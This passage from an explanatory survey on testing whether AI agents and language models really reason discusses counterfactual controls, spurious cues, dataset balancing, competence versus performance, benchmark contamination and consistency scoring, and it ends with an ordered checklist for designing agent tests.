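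Training produced a sharper contrast. Vashishtha and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on programs with simple branches, once by having it imitate a stronger model's reasoning and once by reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers. The table shows how often the model gave exactly the right set of answers.

| Program type | Before training | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
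| Simple branches, as in training | 13.9% | 59.0% | 67.8% |
| Several hidden values | 17.9% | 23.3% | 36.3% |
| Loops | 3.3% | 2.1% | 8.1% |

Both methods looked successful on familiar programs, but only reinforcement learning improved scores on programs with loops. It also helped with word problems, such as finding a bill's total when the price includes an unstated fee, while imitation did not. Still, 8.1% is a low score, and the researchers found that in many of the remaining errors, the model had followed the right steps but calculated incorrectly.

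## What the controls can and cannot show

Every control in these cases can mislead in two ways. An agent that has the ability can fail because of some other part of the altered test, and an agent that uses a shortcut can pass because the shortcut still works. The table gives an example of each risk for the main control in each case.

| Case and control | Rival explanation it tests | How an able agent could fail | How a shortcut could survive |
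|---|---|---|---|
| Animal-AI: transparent barriers | The agent just heads for visible food | It handles the controls badly or sees too little | Pushing and sliding gets round a short, straight wall |
| Cheese maze: moving the cheese | The agent goes to the corner, whatever is there | It gets lost in an unfamiliar part of the maze | It follows another cue, such as the goal's colour |
| Taxi model: forced detours | The model repeats familiar kinds of route | Repeated detours make it lose its place on a good map | A few detours may lead to other familiar routes |
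| MazeBench and GridProbe: picture and text | The model misreads the picture but can plan | The text notation is hard to read too | A fixed answer, such as "unreachable", works in both formats |
| MultiNet: adding or removing a switch | The agent can reach the goal without the switch | It takes the switch for decoration | It toggles everything it steps on |
| VSI-Bench: withholding the video | The text gives the answer away | It would have answered by looking, though the text was enough | An untrained blind model doesn't know the common answers |
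| OpenLock: practice with the same or a different structure | Practice teaches only colours and controls | The score covers a stage where structure hardly helps | Without the mismatched group, general practice looks like transfer |
| Blicket detector: any-one and all-together rules | The player assumes that one object is enough | The evidence it was given fits both rules | It answers before reaching the difficult part |

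Making a control stricter usually lowers the risk that an agent passes by using a shortcut, but raises the risk that a capable agent fails. A tight step limit stops wall followers, but it also stops an agent that is still learning the maze. Detours on three quarters of the taxi's turns expose a poor map, but can also cause a model with a good map to fail. Running a control at several levels of severity is therefore more informative than running it at one, because it also shows the level at which an agent starts to fail.

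### A control covers only the cues it changes

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, give a formal version of the idea behind many of these controls. If x and x′ are two versions of an input that differ only in something irrelevant, a system should respond to both in the same way:

f(x) = f(x′),

where f is the system's response. They call this counterfactual invariance. For a maze agent, x might have a grey floor and x′ a blue one, and f would be the agent's route. The counterfactual tests in the earlier cases mostly check the opposite requirement, that the response should change when something relevant does.

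An agent that ignores the colour of the floor in one test may still depend on the colour of the walls, or on the colour of the floor when the walls are red. With ten features that each have two values, a tester can make ten single changes to a maze, but the features can be combined in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways. Nobody tests every combination, so passing never rules out every shortcut.

Comparing averages over a large, balanced test can miss an agent's reliance on a cue. Fawkes and Evans (2023) show in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* that counterfactual invariance implies certain kinds of statistical independence, but observing such independence doesn't establish invariance or even limit how badly a system violates it. Suppose an agent turns left at a red door and right at a blue one when it starts in the north, and does the reverse when it starts in the south. If the tester balances colours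 and starts but doesn't record the starts, the agent will turn left equally often with either colour, even though repainting the door would reverse every choice. Matched pairs would reveal this because they compare the agent's choices in the same maze when only the door's colour changes.

### Should any single cue predict the answer?

Some researchers would rather remove cues from the test than look for them in the agent. This raises the question of which cues count as faults. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, give a strict answer for language tests: any single feature that predicts the answer is an artefact, meaning a flaw in the data. The word "amazing" usually appears in favourable film reviews, but a competent reader knows that it can also appear in "hardly amazing" or in a sarcastic remark. A test of understanding should therefore make it impossible to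 gain anything from the word alone. With two equally common answers, this requires

p(y | xᵢ) = ½

for every answer y and every feature xᵢ.

Gardner and colleagues show how easily people break this condition. The same argument works for mazes. Suppose a designer draws random mazes, half of which have a route to the goal, but dislikes impossible mazes with red doors. Whenever one comes up, the designer throws it away with probability r and draws again. Among the remaining mazes with red doors, the share that has a route is

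1/(2 − r).

If r is 10%, the share is 52.6%. In a sample of n mazes with red doors, the observed share would stand out as unlikely to be chance if it exceeded

½ + z/(2√n),

where a larger z makes the check stricter. With z = 3, the limit is 65% for 100 mazes and 51.5% for 10,000. The small test would therefore look clean and the large one would not, although the designer had the same habit in both. Collecting more mazes in the same way makes the artefact easier to find, and easier for a model to learn, without making it any smaller.

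Models do pick up such weak cues. Gardner and colleagues tested a model trained on SNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They gave the model single words instead of sentences. On average, its probability for an answer was 8 to 15 percentage points higher with the words most strongly associated with that answer than with the words least associated with it. For a model trained on a much smaller dataset, the difference was 2 points. These figures may not carry over to whole sentences because, as they admit, a one-word input is very unnatural.

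The analysis by Gardner and colleagues also applies to editing, which is how testers make many counterfactual tests. Under some strong simplifying assumptions, edits to a biased dataset remove its single-feature artefacts only if they change the correct answer about half the time. Suppose most mazes with red doors have a route, and a tester edits each maze so that its answer always changes. Any red door left in place now predicts "no route", so the edited mazes have the same artefact in reverse. Gardner and colleagues examined two sets of edited texts. In a set of yes-or-no questions, edits involving a typical word changed the answer 43% of the time, and nearly all the artefacts disappeared. In a set of film reviews, every edit changed the answer, and the edited reviews had about as many artefacts as the originals.

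### Cues that matter and cues that don't

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies that a feature can predict the answer and still be irrelevant to it. If reviewers like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" will predict praise in "the pizza was amazing". Replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the sentence favourable, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" does not. The correlation between "pizza" and praise is more worrying because it will fail as soon as the reviewers' tastes change, whereas the one between "amazing" and praise will fail only if the word's meaning changes.

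Balancing a feature across answers also doesn't show that the feature is irrelevant. Suppose reviews say that a dish "was" or "wasn't" either "delicious" or "disappointing", and all four combinations are equally common. No single word predicts whether a review is favourable, but changing any one of these words reverses the review's meaning. Eisenstein recommends concentrating on features that predict the answer even though changing them would not change the answer. The designer needs some knowledge of the task to identify these features, because statistics alone can't identify them.

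Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, make a similar distinction with two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that the answer would change if the feature changed, in cases where both are present. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature would produce the answer, in cases where both are absent. Both probabilities are zero for the colour of a maze's floor. A locked door across the only corridor is often necessary for the answer "no route", because opening it may well create a route, but it is not sufficient, because the agent may be able to get a key.

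A tester can check whether an agent relies on floor colour by changing the colour and expecting the same answer. The same test doesn't work for the locked door, because an agent that understands doors should change its answer when the door is unlocked. The tester instead needs mazes where the door is always locked and only some contain a reachable key. But the agent must then also recognise the key, so if it fails, it may be because it didn't recognise the key.

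Joshi and colleagues tested whether language models wrongly assume that one sentence follows from another when the two share most of their words. On sentence pairs where this assumption fails, RoBERTa-large was right 56.2% of the time in the harder of two challenge sets and 93.6% in the easier one. The smaller BERT-base scored 12.9% and 82.5%. The harder set also used grammar that was rare in the models' training data, so its low scores can't all be due to the shortcut. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) sets three requirements for such benchmarks. MultiNLI, the collection behind the easier set, met none of them, which is unsurprising because its makers designed it for something else.

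### The case against full balance

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, accept the reasoning about single words and argue that it extends to combinations of words. Suppose a training set has four examples, where "very good" and "not bad" are favourable and "very bad" and "not good" are unfavourable. Each word appears once with each label, so the set is balanced in the strict sense. A model can still memorise the four pairs without understanding "not", and will then misread "not very good". If single words are suspect because context can reverse them, pairs and longer combinations are suspect for the same reason.

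Balancing every combination would leave nothing to learn. For example, suppose a staircase lamp has a switch at each end of the stairs and is on only when the switches are in different positions. Neither switch alone predicts whether the lamp is on, but the two together determine it. To balance the pairs as well, a designer would have to add cases in which the same positions give the opposite result, and nobody could then learn how the lamp works. Schwartz and Stanovsky doubt that any level of balance removes every false cue and keeps everything useful.

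They also doubt that such a level would be desirable. When people lack information, they rely on default assumptions, such as that an elephant is taller than a zebra, and a model without these assumptions would understand less. The typical height of a dishwasher, which gave away answers in VSI-Bench, is one such assumption, and it would help a household robot with a poor view of the kitchen.

Much of this objection, however, concerns training data, not tests. Including dishwashers of unusual heights in a test does not remove what a model has learned about dishwashers elsewhere. It only prevents answers based on memory from being counted as evidence of vision. Eisenstein's distinction also makes full balance unnecessary, because the switches affect the lamp and so are not false cues, however well they predict it. Schwartz and Stanovsky themselves accept that balancing can remove some false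 correlations and improve generalisation, and they make an exception for social biases, which they do want models to unlearn. For predictable questions, Brown and colleagues similarly leave designers free to accept a bias instead of removing it.

The more lasting part of the objection is that tests force models to answer. Schwartz and Stanovsky gave a model a film review whose writer was greatly surprised but didn't say whether the surprise was pleasant. The model called the review positive with 99.99% confidence, perhaps because "great" and "surprise" usually appear in praise. They suggest letting models decline to answer or ask for more information. A maze test could hide part of some maps and accept "can't tell" when the answer depends on the hidden part. An agent that guessed from a cue on those maps would lose marks.

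### When an able agent fails

Psychologists distinguish what a creature knows or can work out (competence) from what it does on a particular occasion (performance). Firestone argues in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that researchers should apply this distinction to machines. Babies who drop their toys may know something about gravity but have poor control of their hands. Researchers found that babies stared longer at an object floating without support than at one resting on a surface, which suggests that the babies expected the floating object to fall.

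Removing an obstacle can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees can't produce the sounds of English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, with human parents and taught him sign language. He learned some signs and short phrases but never mastered the grammar. Because signing doesn't require a human voice, his failure to master the grammar was much better evidence of a real limit than a failure to speak would have been.

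For comparisons between people and machines, Firestone recommends giving the machine human constraints, giving people the machine's constraints, or adapting the task to each. Adapting the task is the riskiest option, because the two versions may no longer measure the same thing. This happened when CheeseBench turned a hidden platform into a visible symbol.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, describe three kinds of obstacle that can stop a language model from showing an ability it has. The first is an extra demand of the task. Models often do better on grammar tests when researchers measure which of two sentences the model assigns a higher probability than when they ask it which is better, because it doesn't have to make an explicit judgement about grammar. The second is too little computation, as when a model has to solve a maze without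 writing anything down. The third is interference inside the network. One network learned a general method for an arithmetic task but kept making mistakes on new problems until later training removed the answers it had memorised. A network can evidently have both an ability and a shortcut, so finding one doesn't rule out the other.

Counterfactual tests are especially prone to the first problem. Millière and Rathkopf describe a dispute over language models that did well on puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?", but worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet. The researchers concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Others replied that a shuffled alphabet requires the solver to count positions, which language models do badly without a tool. Shuffling the alphabet was meant to make the puzzles unfamiliar, but it may also have added a counting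 task.

Blaming a failure on an extra demand of the test requires evidence, because otherwise any failure could be excused this way. Millière and Rathkopf require that the extra demand lower performance and that it be separate from the ability under test. A tester can check the first condition by removing the demand, as GridProbe did when it replaced the second grid with brackets. Whether the second condition holds depends on how the tester defines the ability. In the taxi dispute, for example, keeping track of position counts as an extra demand only if the question is whether the model has learned the streets.

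The human results in a comparison need the same scrutiny. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* extends Buckner's complaint about exaggerated human abilities to research on neural networks. AutumnBench's generous human score is an example.

### Three meanings of "genuine" reasoning

Some disagreements about shortcuts would remain even if every test were perfect, because researchers object to shortcuts for different reasons. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) examines how 287 papers use the word "spurious". In 44% the complaint is that the correlation won't hold for new data, in 36% that it is irrelevant to the task, in 28% that it is harmful, and in 18% that a person wouldn't use it. Some papers make more than one complaint. A cue can be open to some of these objections but not others. "Genuine" reasoning likewise has at least three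 meanings.

On the first view, an agent reasons only if the right kind of process produces its answers. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (Højer, 2025) describes a language model as a function that takes the preceding text and returns a probability for each possible next token. Its reasoning-like answers reflect learned statistical regularities, not explicit logical rules, so they aren't guaranteed to be consistent. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) compares such a model to a student who has seen many worked examples and can solve a new problem in the same format. On this account, outperforming people at some tasks doesn't establish that the model understands those tasks.

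The lack of a guarantee is a reason for caution, but describing a network as a function from preceding text to the next token doesn't settle how it solves a maze. A program that searched every maze correctly and wrote out the route would fit the same description. Researchers have to look inside a particular network to find out whether it contains something like that search. Beckmann and colleagues suggest how, using two conditions from philosophy: the internal pattern must share the structure of the thing it represents, and the system must use that pattern. Their tests of the taxi model's streets address the first condition, and the teleportation edit addresses the second. Checking these conditions requires access to the network's internals, so no behavioural score can fully satisfy them.

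People may not meet a strict version of this standard either. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) proposes that people usually reason by relating a problem to familiar patterns, so the particular people and places in the problem affect their answer even when its logical form stays the same. If so, finding that a model matches patterns would not distinguish it from a person. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) argues that models which work through a problem in written steps, using each step to refine the next, do a limited part of what people do when they reason, and that this part should be called reasoning.

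The second view judges reasoning by how widely success extends. Millière and Rathkopf argue that a network which has learned a general method of addition is competent at addition even if no person adds that way. A network that has only memorised a large table of sums is not, because it can't handle a sum outside the table. They use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for dismissing a method only because it isn't human. A test on this view needs changed facts, new appearances and unfamiliar problems. It doesn't require examining the network's internals, although doing so may help to predict where success will end. It is hard to decide how much variation is enough, because a large enough table could cover any test, and people also fail when a problem becomes strange enough.

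On the third view, only the result matters. The DeepMind framework comes close to this view because it is neutral about method. If someone wants a robot to fetch parts in one warehouse, a rule that always works there is good enough. The test should then sample the tasks the robot will face, in the same proportions, and it needs controls only to ensure that the score is accurate, for example by checking that no answers have leaked.

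This is a reasonable position as long as conditions stay the same. Once the owner moves the shelves, the score is useful only if the robot's rule still works, so the owner has to ask the same question as someone who holds the second view, but about a narrower range of conditions. The second view is therefore the most useful one for designing tests of agents. Testers can use it to specify in advance which results would count against an agent, and they can apply it to models whose developers don't release their internals. It can't explain why an agent failed, though, and that often requires the methods of the first view.

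### When models have seen the controls

A control works only if the problem is new to the agent. Once researchers publish a test, its questions, altered versions and answers can end up in training data, and a model may then pass even the counterfactual version from memory.

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) measures contamination in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. By a conservative rule, 13.8% of the questions were contaminated overall, and 66.7% in the worst subject. Rewording the questions lowered six models' accuracy by an average of 7.0 percentage points. The paper presents this drop as direct evidence that the models partly recognised the original wording.

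The drop could also have come from rewordings that were harder or less clear than the originals. The largest drops, of 19.8 points, were in law and ethics, whereas the broad category with the most contamination was science and technology. A fairer estimate of the effect of memorization would subtract the drop caused by rewording questions written after the models' training data ended. The models couldn't have memorized those questions, so any drop on them would measure the effect of rewording alone.

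A model can't have memorised items that a program has just generated, but it may have learned the patterns that program produces, as a model trained on new questions from VSI-Bench's templates did. Designers therefore need to change the program from time to time, as well as the items. Keeping questions private also helps, though it prevents outsiders from checking them for cues. Humanity's First Exam, a benchmark from November 2026, keeps most of its questions private.

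### Right once and right every time

Most scores in this field come from one attempt at each problem, or an average over a few. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures how often models are consistently right. The benchmark has 544 easy questions, grouped into 136 families of four close variants. One task is to count the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them.

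The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Each also gave at least one right answer in every family of four question variants. But on average they solved all four variants on every attempt in 85.8% of families (range 80.5% to 92.4%). Across all 18 models, the share of families solved at least once was 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points higher than the share solved every time.

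The best models' mistakes were probably concentrated in certain families. Passing a family takes at least eight right answers, because each of its four variants is attempted at least twice. A model with an independent 97% chance of getting each answer right would pass at most 0.97⁸ = 78% of families, and the best models passed more than that. According to Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, 31% of all wrong answers misjudged a position, direction or path in a picture, and 23% miscounted objects. Errors in visual perception made up 73% in total, and Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning helped much less with these than with text.

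Models would presumably score higher on a random sample of easy questions than they did here. Kelly and colleagues built each family from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries, and they chose questions on which a failure would look absurd. The benchmark also has only two families on causal and counterfactual reasoning, so it tests causal reasoning much less than visual perception.

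Reporting results for repeated runs of the same version separately from results across different versions would help to identify shortcuts. If a model always solves three versions of a maze and always fails the fourth, something about the fourth version matters, and comparing it with the others may reveal the cue. If a model instead fails each version occasionally, it is erratic, and a search for a cue may find nothing. A single combined score makes these two models look equally unreliable.

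### An order for applying the controls

Some controls are cheap and affect how a tester should interpret the others, so it makes sense to start with them. A designer of a new test for agents could proceed in this order:

1. Define the ability, and decide whether keeping track of position, reading the picture and remembering earlier steps are part of it. Write down the simplest rules that could produce success and what each predicts.
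2. Run programs that can't have the ability: one that acts at random, one that always gives the most common answer, and a heuristic agent such as a wall follower. If any of them does well, change the test before trying it on a model.
3. Withhold the input that the agent ought to need. Do this with an untrained model and with one trained on part of the test.
4. Remove the cues that these steps reveal, then repeat the steps. If this means deleting items, compare the result with deleting the same number at random.
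5. Check that an agent with the ability could pass. An exact solver shows that each task is possible, and people using the same interface show whether it is usable. Give the agent the information in a second format, and enough time and memory.
6. Use matched pairs to change one fact at a time. Include changes that should alter the behaviour and changes that shouldn't, and vary how severe they are.
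7. Test transfer to problems that look different, with one comparison group that starts fresh and another that has practised on a different structure.
8. Repeat every item and its variants several times, and report the share that the agent gets right every time alongside the average.
9. If the network's internals are available, use them to explain the failures that remain. Begin with a probe, then edit the activity.

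The designer should set aside some private items before any outside model takes the test, because every later step depends on having problems that no model has seen.
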